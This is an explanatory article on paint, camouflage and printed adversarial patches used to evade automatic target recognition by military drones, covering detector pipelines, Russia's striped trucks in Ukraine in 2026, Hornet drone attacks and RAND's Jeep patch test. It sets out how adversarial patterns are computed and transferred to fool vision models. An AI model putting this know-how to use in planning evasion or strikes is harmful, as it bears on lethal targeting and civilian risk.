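# Camouflage, uniforms and paint used to evade recognition by military AI

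## How machines recognise soldiers and vehicles, and how a change of appearance can interfere

Camouflage against machine recognition changes how soldiers, vehicles or equipment look so that software fails to find or identify them in images from drones and other sensors. Older camouflage only had to fool human observers. Armed forces now also use automatic target recognition, which is software that finds and classifies targets in sensor data. People who expect to be observed by these sensors have responded with paint, patterned cloth, nets, heat-blocking covers and disguise. The best-known case is the striped trucks that Russian forces drove in Ukraine in 2026.

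Ukraine's drones produce more than 50,000 video streams a month along the front, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*, and a system called Avengers searches such footage for Russian equipment. The Defence Ministry said in 2025 that Avengers could identify about 70 percent of the enemy equipment in a video stream and took 2.2 seconds to detect an object. By those figures, it misses about 30 percent of equipment anyway, so any claim that a paint scheme works has to be judged against that miss rate.

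### From camera to strike

A frame of drone video is a grid of pixels, and recognising a truck in it depends heavily on how many of those pixels fall on the truck. This is determined partly by the ground sample distance, the length on the ground that one pixel covers. *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024) uses aerial photographs at 12.5 centimetres per pixel, which makes a five-metre car 40 pixels long. Many recognition systems then shrink the picture. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) compares eight publicly available models, all with an input of 640 by 640 pixels. At that size, a truck 60 pixels long in a frame 1,920 pixels wide shrinks to 20 pixels, and its doors and wheels more or less merge.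 Every model in the comparison had difficulty with small objects seen from the air. Cheap cameras make recognition harder still. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said that the cameras on first-person-view drones, small craft that a pilot steers through a video link, could not recognise targets 500 metres away.

The frame goes to a detector, a model that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class ("truck", "person") and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. In the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, one neural network predicts all the boxes and classes in a single pass, which is fast enough for live video. Whoever deploys the detector sets a confidence threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection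 with GenAI image editing*, kept boxes above 0.35 when they used a detector to label pictures automatically. Lowering the threshold finds more trucks but also produces more false detections, such as haystacks labelled as trucks.

A tracker then links the boxes around an object in successive frames into a single track. It can usually keep following a target when the detector misses it for a few frames.

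If the drone is to attack, the next step is lock-on. Stepanenko describes drones that store an image of the target and follow it even when it moves, so the attack can continue after jamming has cut the operator's link. The software need not classify the target, because it can compare each new frame with the stored image, which includes any new paint. Paint that stops a detector from recognising a truck may therefore have no effect once an operator has selected the truck as a target, and a bold pattern might even make it easier to follow.

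The human's place in this chain varies. With a search tool such as Avengers, the software comes first, so an analyst who relies on its alerts may never look at a truck it missed. With lock-on, the operator comes first. This was the only arrangement in which armies had used machine vision at scale in attack drones by August 2026, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation.

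That investigation concerned an exception, in which a Russian Molniya drone flew at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. The drone carried a camera and a small Nvidia computer but had no antenna. Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the destination and that onboard software selected the final target, probably propane tanks. In September, Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone had selected and struck a target by itself, though with the help of a map that people had drawn. When software selects the target alone, nobody is there to recognise a truck that the software misses because of its unusual paint.

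### What a detector learns from labelled pictures

A detector learns what a truck looks like from labelled photographs, not from a written description. People draw boxes around the objects in many photographs and name them, and training adjusts the detector's parameters until its boxes and names match theirs as closely as possible. MS COCO, a standard public collection, holds 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects in 91 classes, including cars, people and apples.

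Military pictures are far scarcer. Stein and colleagues, most of them at the Dutch defence research organisation TNO, used 24 training images for each of 15 vehicle types. Liezenga and colleagues instead took models trained on civilian pictures and tested them on 3,316 frames of soldiers, tanks, trucks and cars from military sites in France and Norway. The models only had to distinguish "person" from "vehicle", but the best of them only approached 30 percent average precision, a standard accuracy score on which 100 is perfect. Extra training on drone pictures of Chinese cities improved results on frames shot from the air but worsened them on frames shot from the ground. Armies at war have better material. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported a plan to train drone software on 500,000 hours of video from Ukraine.

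During training, a model learns to use any cue that helps it predict the label. If every tank in the training images is plain green, or has a white number on its turret, the model learns to treat green paint and white numbers as evidence of a tank. Stein and colleagues call such cues visual shortcuts. They work on pictures like those in the training set and fail elsewhere. Repainting a vehicle can therefore interfere with recognition without changing the vehicle's shape.

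How much a change of appearance interferes with recognition depends on which cues a model uses, and researchers disagree about that. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues blended the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a boat filled with the texture of chairs. Convolutional networks, then the usual design for image recognition, tended to identify these images by texture, while people went by shape. The group also trained networks on pictures with randomised textures, and those networks relied more on shape, according to *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025). The preference for texture therefore came at least partly from the training pictures.

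Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They object that the blended pictures spread the misleading texture over the background as well as the object. In their own test, they removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A conventionally trained network kept about 80 percent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture and 92 percent when they removed colour. When they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the contours of parts but leaves the surface intact, it kept 28 percent, compared with 65 percent for a more modern network and 76 percent for people.

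Paint may still interfere with recognition based on shape, because a painted edge and a real edge can look alike in a photograph. A bold pattern can therefore disrupt the apparent contours of a door or a wheel arch as well as the look of the surface. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks trained on overhead imagery depended more on texture and colour than networks trained on everyday photographs. The overhead networks identified whole scenes, such as fields and housing, rather than vehicles, so the result is only suggestive for a drone looking down at a truck.

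### A truck before and after repainting

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a detector adds up evidence for "truck" and turns the total, z, into a score with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The total starts at −2.0, since most patches of ground contain no truck. The outline, cab and wheels add 1.9. Plain green paint, which most trucks in the training pictures have, adds 1.0. So z is 0.9 and the score is 0.71, above a threshold of 0.50.

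The crew now covers the truck in pale blotches. The outline still contributes 1.9, but the paint counts slightly against "truck", at −0.3. The total drops to −0.4, the score to 0.40, and the software discards the box. A person would still recognise the vehicle at a glance. (Real networks do not keep their evidence in separate columns like this, and the blotches would probably disturb the outline's contribution too.)

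Over the next few frames the light and angle shift a little:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in green paint | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Score after repainting | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

The repainted truck scores above the detection threshold in two of five frames. If the tracker requires three consecutive detections to start a track, it won't track the truck during these frames. If it requires only one, the paint delays tracking by a single frame. The opponent can also lower the threshold to 0.35 and detect the truck in all five frames, but the system will then also report sheds that score 0.36 as vehicles.

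### Missed, misclassified or lost

In the example, no box survived, so the detector missed the truck. If the repainting had instead produced scores of 0.40 for "truck" and 0.55 for "bus", a box would have survived with the wrong label, which is a misclassification. Whether that protects anyone depends on how the opponent treats buses. A lost track is a failure later in the process, when the system has been following a target and then loses it. Stepanenko describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, diverted at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

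Published results measure different things, so their percentages are not comparable. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues take the number of vehicles that a detector found before the change of appearance but missed after it, subtract the number it missed before but found after, and divide by the number it found before. A result of 70 percent means that the detector found 70 percent fewer vehicles after the change.

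Stein and colleagues report mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 percent for how accurately a detector finds and labels objects. To compute it, evaluators lower the detector's confidence threshold in steps, record at each step what share of its boxes are correct and what share of the real objects have a correct box, and average the results over the classes. Wrong labels and badly placed boxes both lower the score, so a fall of 30 points in mAP does not mean that the detector missed 30 vehicles in a hundred. It also does not show how the detector performs at the single threshold a particular drone uses.

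### Concealment, unfamiliarity, disguise and computed patterns

Conventional concealment, such as netting, lowers the contrast between the target and its background and covers the edges that give away its outline. The evader needs to know the terrain and the kind of sensor, but almost nothing else about the recogniser. The same netting also works to some degree against a person with binoculars.

Stein and colleagues measured how camouflage affects a detector trained only on pictures of bare vehicles. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 86.6 on ordinary pictures of seven vehicle types and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. The score fell to 54.1 with branches and other foliage, and to 60.4 with nets. It was 75.4 with multi-spectral covers, which are meant to work against thermal and other sensors as well as the eye. The paper's explanation is that these covers change the surface but leave most of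 the outline visible. The result for multi-spectral covers is only loosely comparable with the others, because it comes from just 69 pictures showing four of the seven types.

This may also have had little to do with concealment in the ordinary sense. Most of the pictures were close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle remained plainly visible. The difficulty was telling one type from another, since most had the same arrangement of barrel, turret, hull and tracks. Part of the loss must come from branches hiding the parts that distinguish the types, and part probably comes from the lack of vehicles with branches on them in the training set.

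The term for that second effect is "out of distribution", meaning unlike the images a model was trained on. An unfamiliar appearance doesn't have to blend into the background. For example, a pink tank in a green field is easy to see, but a model may still give it a low score for "tank". The evader has to guess what the opponent's training pictures lack, and the guess goes out of date because developers can photograph the new paint and add the pictures to the training data. Ukraine's Defence Ministry adds new training data every day, according to UNITED24 Media.

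Disguise is meant to make the recogniser assign the wrong label, so that a tank passes for a lorry or a soldier for a civilian. The evader therefore has to know which classes the recogniser uses and which of them the opponent does not attack. Liezenga and colleagues merged tanks, army trucks, buses and private cars into a single class, "vehicle". Disguising a tank as a bus gains nothing against such a recogniser unless a person or a second program examines the image afterwards.

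An adversarial pattern is a pattern calculated by computer to make a model fail. The designer renders a vehicle with a trial pattern, runs the detector, works out which small colour changes would lower the detector's score, applies them, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The result may look like noise or like ordinary camouflage. To be useful outdoors, the pattern must also keep working as distance, angle and light change, so designers optimise it over many simulated views at once.

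Tests by Yeghiazaryan and colleagues give a rough indication of how much computing a pattern helps, beyond making a vehicle look unusual. They tested patterns on simulated cars seen from above, first in images from the renderer used to compute the patterns and then in more realistic images. On their measure of missed vehicles, random coloured blocks scored 3 percent in the first set and 20 percent in the second. A pattern computed with no restrictions on colour or detail scored 96 and 70 percent.

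That comparison overstates the benefit of computing the pattern, because the random pattern was limited to large blocks and five colours taken from the background. A computed pattern with the same two limits, which also left parts such as the windows bare, scored 13 and 45 percent. Computing the pattern still helped, but much of the difference came from the freedom to use any colour at any level of detail, which a crew painting with brushes does not have.

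Random blocks had little effect on the overhead detectors, while unfamiliar coverings lowered the score of Stein and colleagues' detector by a third. This may be because the overhead detectors only had to find "a small vehicle", while Stein and colleagues' detector had to name one type out of 15, a finer distinction that a change of appearance can more easily disrupt.

### How much the designer of a pattern can know

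To compute a camouflage pattern, a designer needs a recognition model to test it against. In a white-box attack, the designer has access to the inner workings of the model the opponent uses. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the term strictly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and describes such attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the designer can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a small number for a commercial online service, but an army cannot submit that many trial patterns to an enemy drone and see how it scores them.

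The remaining option is transfer. The designer trains or downloads a substitute model, uses full access to it to develop a pattern, and hopes the pattern also works against the target model. It often does to some extent, and NIST reports one explanation from the literature, that different models learn overlapping boundaries between classes.

A paint pattern designed to fool a detector is more likely to work if the designer and the opponent start from the same public software, which is plausible. The detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested are free to download, and Stepanenko cites an expert who said in May 2025 that Ukraine's AI capabilities came from commercial and open-source technology. But the opponent will have retrained the public model on pictures the designer has never seen, and a crew under a drone can't tell whether the paint is working.

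Captured equipment can reveal how an enemy's drones recognise their targets. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said that they could read both the terrain images stored for navigation and the code that showed which objects the drone was to attack. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) describes the code as showing a propane-tank classifier. Knowing which objects a drone looks for is enough to plan a disguise. Computing a pattern to fool the drone requires the trained network itself, and neither Meduza nor DroneXL reports that investigators recovered it. However, a drone that recognises objects without a radio link has to carry its network on board, so a wreck in good condition could in principle give its captors white-box access, at least until the next software update.

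People trying to evade recognition in practice may not use optimisation. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The fraudsters had made these by cropping, masking or blurring the images, without using optimisation.

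## Russia's striped trucks in Ukraine, 2026

The Russian crews who painted stripes on their trucks in 2026 also seem not to have optimised the pattern. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, describes the paint as an "extemporized" response to drones that had begun to attack vehicles on previously safe roads far behind the front.

### The campaign against supply trucks

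Ukraine calls these attacks "middle strikes". An officer of the First Corps Azov, part of Ukraine's National Guard, explained the reasoning in a June 2026 interview, TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. Supplies travel on a soldier's back or in a car close to the front, and farther back in trucks, then long-haul lorries, then trains. A drone that hits a car near the front destroys about 40 litres of fuel, while one that hits a tanker truck in the rear destroys several tons. Russia also has far more road to guard at a depth of 300 kilometres than at 50.

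Azov began testing longer-range versions of its existing drones in early winter and first used them in combat in January or February 2026. They included the US-made Hornet, whose standard version reaches about 50 kilometres. Ukrainian units changed the engines and added other radio links, including Starlink satellite terminals, and the officer said that the modified drones could cover up to 250 kilometres. In May, the corps announced that it was patrolling roads up to 160 kilometres behind the front line (Militarnyi, *1st Azov Corps in Mariupol Begins Destroying Russian Logistics With Hornet Drones*, 2026). Many of the Hornets were apparently instructed to look for trucks in particular (Euromaidan Press, *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks*, 2026). Euromaidan Press reported later that month that they searched mainly along the highway from Rostov-on-Don to occupied Crimea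 and the road between Donetsk and Mariupol.

President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 5 May that Ukraine had quadrupled its strikes beyond 20 kilometres between February and April, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). The Kyiv Independent quoted a Russian military blogger complaining that the drones were burning everything and there was no solution for now. An analysis from the Singapore research institute RSIS (2026) concluded that the strike campaign had tilted the war in Ukraine's favour, and noted that in May Russia recorded its first monthly net loss of territory in years. But the Ukrainian military expert Oleksandr Kovalenko said in UNN's *Ukraine ramps up "drone blockade" of occupied territories* that it was too early to speak of full control over the supply routes.

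### How a Hornet finds and attacks a truck

Perennial Autonomy, which belongs to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes the Hornet drone but does not publish its specifications. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) therefore relies largely on Russian examinations of wreckage, so the technical details below are estimates by the side the drone was attacking.

By these estimates, the Hornet has a wingspan of 2.2 metres and carries a warhead of up to 4.5 kilograms, enough to destroy a truck or a lightly armoured vehicle. Published estimates of its price range from about $5,000 to $12,000. It usually follows a road, flying no higher than 200 metres and cruising at 100 to 120 kilometres an hour. It has two daylight cameras, one facing forward and one facing down. Russian reports from early spring 2026 also describe an experimental forward-facing thermal camera.

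The Azov officer said that commanders divide a road into sections on a map, assign each section to a unit and send drones there in "hunting mode" with a list of priority vehicles from the intelligence services. Ukraine's Defence Ministry described the next steps in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. An operator flies the drone to a designated square of the map, where the onboard computer takes over. The computer can work out the drone's position without satellite navigation by comparing roads, rivers and other terrain with stored satellite pictures. It also searches the video for military equipment and marks whatever it recognises.

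*How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (Okunev, 2026) draws on several days spent with a Hornet crew from Omega, a Ukrainian special forces unit. The operator sees on-screen prompts that name each target's type, chooses a target, gives a "confirm" command and places a cursor over the vehicle. The software locks on and steers the drone to impact, even if the driver accelerates or swerves. The dive needs no radio link, so most of the jammers that Russian vehicles carry are useless against it. Shumlianskyi mentions some misses, in which the software failed to allow for small obstacles during the dive or the drone could not turn sharply enough.

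It is harder to establish how often a human really makes the choice. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. The Azov officer said the drone could recognise and attack a target without an operator, but that the corps's policy is to leave the decision to the operator. Omega's deputy commander for drones told Okunev that detection, guidance and impact could all run automatically. Perennial Autonomy declined to comment on the piloting system.

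Shumlianskyi says the cameras let the drone acquire a target at an average distance of 300 to 500 metres. At cruising speed, a Hornet covers that distance in roughly 9 to 18 seconds. Assuming its software examines 25 frames a second, it would examine between 225 and 450 frames on one approach, with the truck growing larger in the picture. To hide a truck from the software, paint would have to keep the score below the confidence threshold in nearly all of those frames, or at least until the drone has flown past.

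### Stripes and swirls on KamAZ and Ural trucks

Photographs of the painted trucks began circulating in late May. According to United24 Media, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported on 30 May on a KamAZ, a common Russian heavy truck, with contrasting black and white shapes across its body. By 1 June, Newdick had seen pictures of both KamAZ trucks and Urals, another heavy truck, painted with either broad, mostly straight stripes like a zebra's or leaf-like swirls. Both patterns covered most of the vehicle's exterior, including the wheels and tyres. The crews had put white paint, possibly with some black, over the usual dark green.

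Russian military bloggers wrote that the paint was supposed to confuse the guidance of enemy drones, and one named the Hornet. Western researchers thought this plausible. None of these reports includes an estimate of how many trucks carry the paint, and the photographs alone cannot show whether the army ordered it or individual units tried it themselves.

### What dazzle paint did to submarine crews

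Most reports compare the trucks to the "dazzle" ships of the First World War. The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised dazzle paint in 1917 to reduce losses to German submarines. A submarine commander had to aim at where the ship would be when the torpedo arrived. At 12 knots a ship moves about 370 metres in a minute, so a mistake about its speed or heading could make the torpedo miss. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, explains in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) that commanders estimated both from cues such as the height of the masts and the angle of the bow. Dazzle paint obscured those cues but was not meant to hide the ship.

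It is uncertain whether dazzle paint saved ships. Space War's *World Wars camouflage technique could have benefits in modern warfare* (2011) notes that nobody had proved scientifically that it worked, and describes a University of Bristol experiment on whether such patterns change how fast an object appears to move. Nick Scott-Samuel and colleagues showed people two moving patterns on a screen, one plain and one with stripes, zigzags or checks, and asked which moved faster. Zigzags and checks reduced the apparent speed by about 7 percent, but only at high contrast and high speed. The simpler, one-dimensional patterns had no such effect. The researchers concluded that dazzle paint probably had not distorted the apparent speed of ships, which move too slowly. It might, however, help a Land Rover under fire from a rocket-propelled grenade, because a 7 percent error in judging the vehicle's speed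 would make the grenade miss its aiming point by about a metre.

A Hornet keeps its target in view and corrects its course until it hits. It does not need to predict from a single look where a truck will be in a minute, which is the kind of estimate that dazzle paint upset. Newdick writes that the trucks' stripes work on the same basic principle as dazzle paint, with an artificial eye in place of a human one. But if stripes protect a truck from the software, they must do so earlier, by stopping it from recognising the truck.

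### Why a detector might miss a striped truck

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution", meaning they look unlike the images the AI was trained on. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, made the same argument. Forest green and the "Z" symbol of the invasion would be obvious cues for recognizing Russian trucks, and white stripes interfere with the green.

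De Cubber added that military software may be especially easy to confuse in this way because developers have to keep its classes narrow. A developer who trains a detector on military buses, for example, does not want it to detect school buses too. A general truck detector could ignore colour, but one that has to distinguish army trucks from civilian ones on the same road needs some feature to tell them apart, and paint is one of the more obvious differences.

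It is less clear that the stripes themselves help the trucks evade recognition, since they may be too fine to be visible at a distance. The resolution of the Hornet's cameras is not public. Suppose the forward camera has a picture 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, and the stripes are 30 centimetres wide. At 400 metres, one pixel covers 24 centimetres, so a truck eight metres long is 33 pixels long and each stripe is little more than one pixel wide. If the software shrinks the picture to 640 pixels across, one pixel covers 72 centimetres, and the white and green blend into a pale greyish green. At 100 metres, the stripes would be five pixels wide in the full picture and not quite two in the shrunken one.

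On these assumptions, the truck would at first appear to the detector only as an unusual colour, and the zebra stripes would become visible in the last few seconds. The paint could still lower the detector's score, particularly if most of the pale trucks in the training pictures were civilian, but plain light grey might then work nearly as well. The swirls and the stripes might also have much the same effect at long range. If so, switching between them would do less to defeat retraining than their different appearance up close suggests.

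### Tyres on bombers and a test with scale models

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. In August 2023, satellite images showed Tu-95MS bombers at the Engels-2 air base with old tyres laid on their wings and along the top of the fuselage. The War Zone suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare the view below them with a stored picture of the target. From above, a parked bomber is recognisable mainly by its outline. The tyres break up that outline and change how the surface looks, so the bomber matches the stored picture less closely.

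In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, mentioned the tyres while discussing AI models and data. Moore called them a "classic unclassified example" and said many computer vision models had difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Newdick treats this as confirmation of the earlier guess. The remark shows that a senior American official knew of the weakness and took it seriously, but Moore was describing the effect of tyres on vision models in general. It doesn't establish why Russia put the tyres there, and Moore gave no figures and no example of a missile that missed.

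The US Army has also tested simple changes to vehicles. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note from the Army's Engineer Research and Development Center (ERDC), Yu and Chopra used 1/35-scale plastic models of the M2 Bradley infantry fighting vehicle and the M1064 mortar carrier. At that scale a Bradley is about 19 centimetres long. The researchers assembled training and test pictures of the two vehicles and trained a convolutional network that combined two standard designs, ResNet and Inception. They then altered the appearance of the plastic models by hand and photographed them with a smartphone.

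The network's performance got worse, which supports the idea behind the striped trucks. The note's summary does not include the size of the drop, so the result does not show how large the effect would be. The set-up also differed from a drone attack. The network was a classifier, which labels a picture without first having to find the vehicle in a landscape. A phone held near a plastic model gives a sharper picture than a small camera several hundred metres from a moving truck. A network trained on few pictures of few vehicles may also be easier to disrupt than one trained on months of combat video.

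In Stein and colleagues' photographs of real vehicles, camouflage mainly hid the exact type of vehicle. That would be of little use to a truck driver, whose truck would still be hit if the software mistook a Ural for a KamAZ.

### What thermal cameras and human operators change

The most common objection to the paint is that it only affects what a daylight camera records. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, said in an article carried by Modern Ghana that dazzle paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relied mainly on thermal imaging, which detects the heat of engines and bodies. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, was less certain. He said much depends on how a drone combines its daylight and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint itself reduces the truck's heat signature.

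This objection may apply less to the Hornet than to other drones. The standard model seems to have had only daylight cameras, and the thermal camera was still being tested in early spring. The Defence Ministry says that its systems use heat signatures, geometry and surface texture to tell real equipment from decoys, but it was describing a whole class of drones, and a Hornet without a thermal camera cannot detect heat signatures.

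The drones' human operators are a more serious problem for the Russian crews. Humphreys thinks the paint may work better than many people realise, but he also said that a human can easily see through it. In July, his own laboratory pointed out that remote human operators still fly the drones (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine*, 2026). Newdick adds that striped trucks stand out far more than ordinary green ones, so the paint is only worth having where no Ukrainian is likely to look at the video.

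An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose ten green trucks and ten striped trucks pass under a drone, and the software marks seven of the green ones and four of the striped ones. An operator closely watching this one drone notices 80 percent of the green trucks the software missed and 95 percent of the striped ones, because stripes catch the eye. An operator overseeing several drones at once notices only 20 percent of the missed green trucks and 30 percent of the missed striped ones.

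| Who watches the video | Green trucks found, out of 10 | Striped trucks found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| An operator with one drone | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| An operator with several drones | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Nobody | 7.0 | 4.0 |

With a careful operator, the stripes do slightly more harm than good. They begin to help when the operator has little attention to spare, and help most when the drone searches for targets without an operator. The middle row, where the operator's attention is limited, may be the most realistic. RFE/RL describes the Hornet's attack as "choose-and-forget", which could allow one person to supervise several drones, and the Azov officer said that launching several at once was one of the benefits of the AI. An operator doing this probably relies on the software's markers to know where to look.

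The paint does little once the operator has placed the cursor on a striped truck, because lock-on does not depend on recognising a truck. Newdick likewise assumes the Russians meant the paint to work during the automatic search, not the final dive.

### What the Ukrainian crews report

The Azov officer said in June that no Russian tactic was effective in protecting supplies, but that Russia might find an answer in a month or so. The officer mentioned nets deep in Russian-held territory and men with shotguns every 50 metres along critical roads, but not paint. TWZ ran photographs of the striped trucks beside this part of the interview, which makes the officer's remark look as if it were specifically about the paint.

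In July an operator in the Omega crew with the call sign Malina told Okunev that the Russians believed the stripes confused the drone's target recognition. "I won't say too much, but we welcome their painting efforts", Malina said, adding that the Russians should keep going. Asked in effect how well the paint and the Russian air defences were working, Malina pointed to the crew's strike statistics, which Okunev's outlet withheld for security reasons.

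Malina's answer could mean that the stripes help the crew, for instance by making army trucks easy to tell apart from civilian traffic. It could also be a taunt. The statement is weak evidence either way, because a soldier whose drones had trouble with striped trucks would be unlikely to tell a journalist, and one who benefited from the stripes might be wiser to keep quiet. It carries some weight because it comes from somebody who had watched Hornet video for months. But crews would tend to underrate the paint even if they answered honestly, because they would not know about the striped trucks that both they and the software had missed.

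Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL only that the Russians were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was adapting too. One of the Russian bloggers who publicised the paint thought it unlikely to have any effect on modern algorithms, and wrote that only combat experience would show whether it worked. That doubt deserves some attention because a Russian military blogger might want to believe the paint works, though the blogger had no more data than anyone else.

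No measured hit rates for striped trucks are public. Pictures of burnt striped trucks can't show whether the stripes work, since they include only trucks that the drones found. A fair comparison would need to count the striped and plain trucks that drove the same roads in the same weeks, and how many of each the software marked before an operator pointed to them. Ukraine could get the second count from its recorded video, at least for trucks that a later viewer can spot, but it has no reason to publish the result during the war. Russia knows which of its trucks came back, but not whether the software missed them or no drone was there.

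The paint may be worth using even if its effect is small. Marijan describes it as quick and cheap, and as typical of a war of attrition, in which each side collects small advantages and makes the other spend effort on adapting. A few tins of paint would pay for themselves if they saved one truck in fifty, unless the stripes also drew the attention of operators who would have overlooked a green truck.

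### Retraining on stripes and the risk of false alarms

Even those who expect the paint to work do not expect it to work for long. Humphreys said that developers would have to retrain the software on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, and that the Russians could then change the pattern and make them retrain it again. Swirls appeared soon after the stripes, which may have been such a change or just a different crew's preference. Newdick points out that developers can also train on computer-generated scenes, without waiting for enough photographs, but considers it unclear how hard it would be to keep up with endless new patterns. Moore had similarly worried that programmers could spend a great deal of time on one disguise and gain very little once the next arrived.

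The speed of this cycle depends on how quickly Ukraine can retrain and distribute its software and how quickly Russian units can repaint their trucks. It would be hard to repaint thousands of trucks each time the software changed, and the Russians would have to guess when that had happened.

Retraining could also make the stripes a disadvantage. Newdick observes that nothing else on the battlefield looks like a zebra-striped truck, so Ukraine could train a drone to look for the stripes and treat anything that has them as hostile. The software would then no longer need to tell army trucks from civilian ones by their shape.

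Marijan warns that heavy training on one pattern could make a system flag other things that resemble it, including printed designs on buildings and the logos of civilian vehicles. The system would then be using stripes as a visual shortcut, in the same way that one can use green paint. This matters on the roads where the Hornet searches for targets, because civilians use them too.

When targets are rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a road carries 5 striped army trucks for every 995 civilian vehicles. A retrained detector that finds 90 percent of the striped trucks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the civilian vehicles would correctly mark an average of 4.5 trucks and mistakenly mark about 10 civilian vehicles. An operator who looks at each marked vehicle can dismiss a delivery van with a striped logo, but a drone that attacks without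 human confirmation would attack it.

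## Printed patches seen from the air, from RAND's Jeep test to a 2026 decal study

Several research groups have put computed patterns on vehicles and filmed them from above. Most of the patterns were adversarial patches, which are confined to a flat area such as a poster on a roof. RAND, an American research organisation, reached one of the most sceptical conclusions after its researchers drove a Jeep carrying such patches around a property in the California desert.

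### A Jeep in the Mojave Desert

Two publications describe the test. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) is written for military readers, and *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details. A drone filmed the Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet (122 metres). The researchers ran the footage through three versions of a well-known detector, Faster R-CNN. They had trained one on satellite pictures, one on photographs from aircraft and one on RAND's own drone pictures of a Humvee in the desert.

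They designed the patches with full access to these detectors and first tested them digitally, by pasting them into test pictures from the same three collections. For comparison, they also pasted in patches of random colours. The results for the larger of two patch sizes, in mean average precision (mAP), were:

| Detector trained on | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | 5 | 3 | 2 |
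| Photographs from aircraft | 45 | 27 | 0 |
| Drone pictures of a Humvee | 71 | 71 | 2 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as detection rates of nearly zero. But false boxes also lower mAP, and the patches produced many of them. Hartnett and colleagues also report average recall, roughly the share of real vehicles that still get a well-placed box, whatever its score. On the aircraft photographs, recall fell from 62 to 1 percent, so the patch did hide the cars. On the Humvee pictures, it fell only from 77 to 73 percent. The detector still drew a box around the Humvee in most of these pictures, along with many false ones, so the patch worked more as a decoy than as concealment.

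For the field test, the team printed patches on four-foot-square sheets of matte paper, fixed some to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. In one publication on the test, Hartnett and colleagues report finding no frame in which the patches worked as intended, but in the other, Zhang and colleagues write that the patches distracted the detectors at low altitude. In their example from 100 feet, the software drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of the one it had previously drawn around the whole vehicle. The effect vanished above about 100 feet because the camera no longer resolved the pattern clearly.

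The accounts are compatible if "as intended" meant suppressing the Jeep's box or filling the patch with false boxes. Either way, the patches did not hide the Jeep, since a drone would fly towards a vehicle whether it had one box or two. Neither publication gives the number of frames in which the patches had an effect, so the 100-foot limit is a judgement from looking at footage.

### Why the printed patches failed

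Hartnett and colleagues checked whether they had made a printing mistake. When they photographed the patches close up with a phone, the detector drew many false boxes on them. A patch pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked. They concluded that the problem came from moving the patches from the screen to the physical world, and suspected the change of scale in particular.

In the satellite pictures, one pixel covers 30 centimetres, so a patch 160 pixels wide would cover a square 48 metres across. The printed patch was 1.2 metres across, about one-fortieth as wide. In a digital test, shrinking either the patch or the picture around it to 89.5 percent of its original size was enough to remove the effect.

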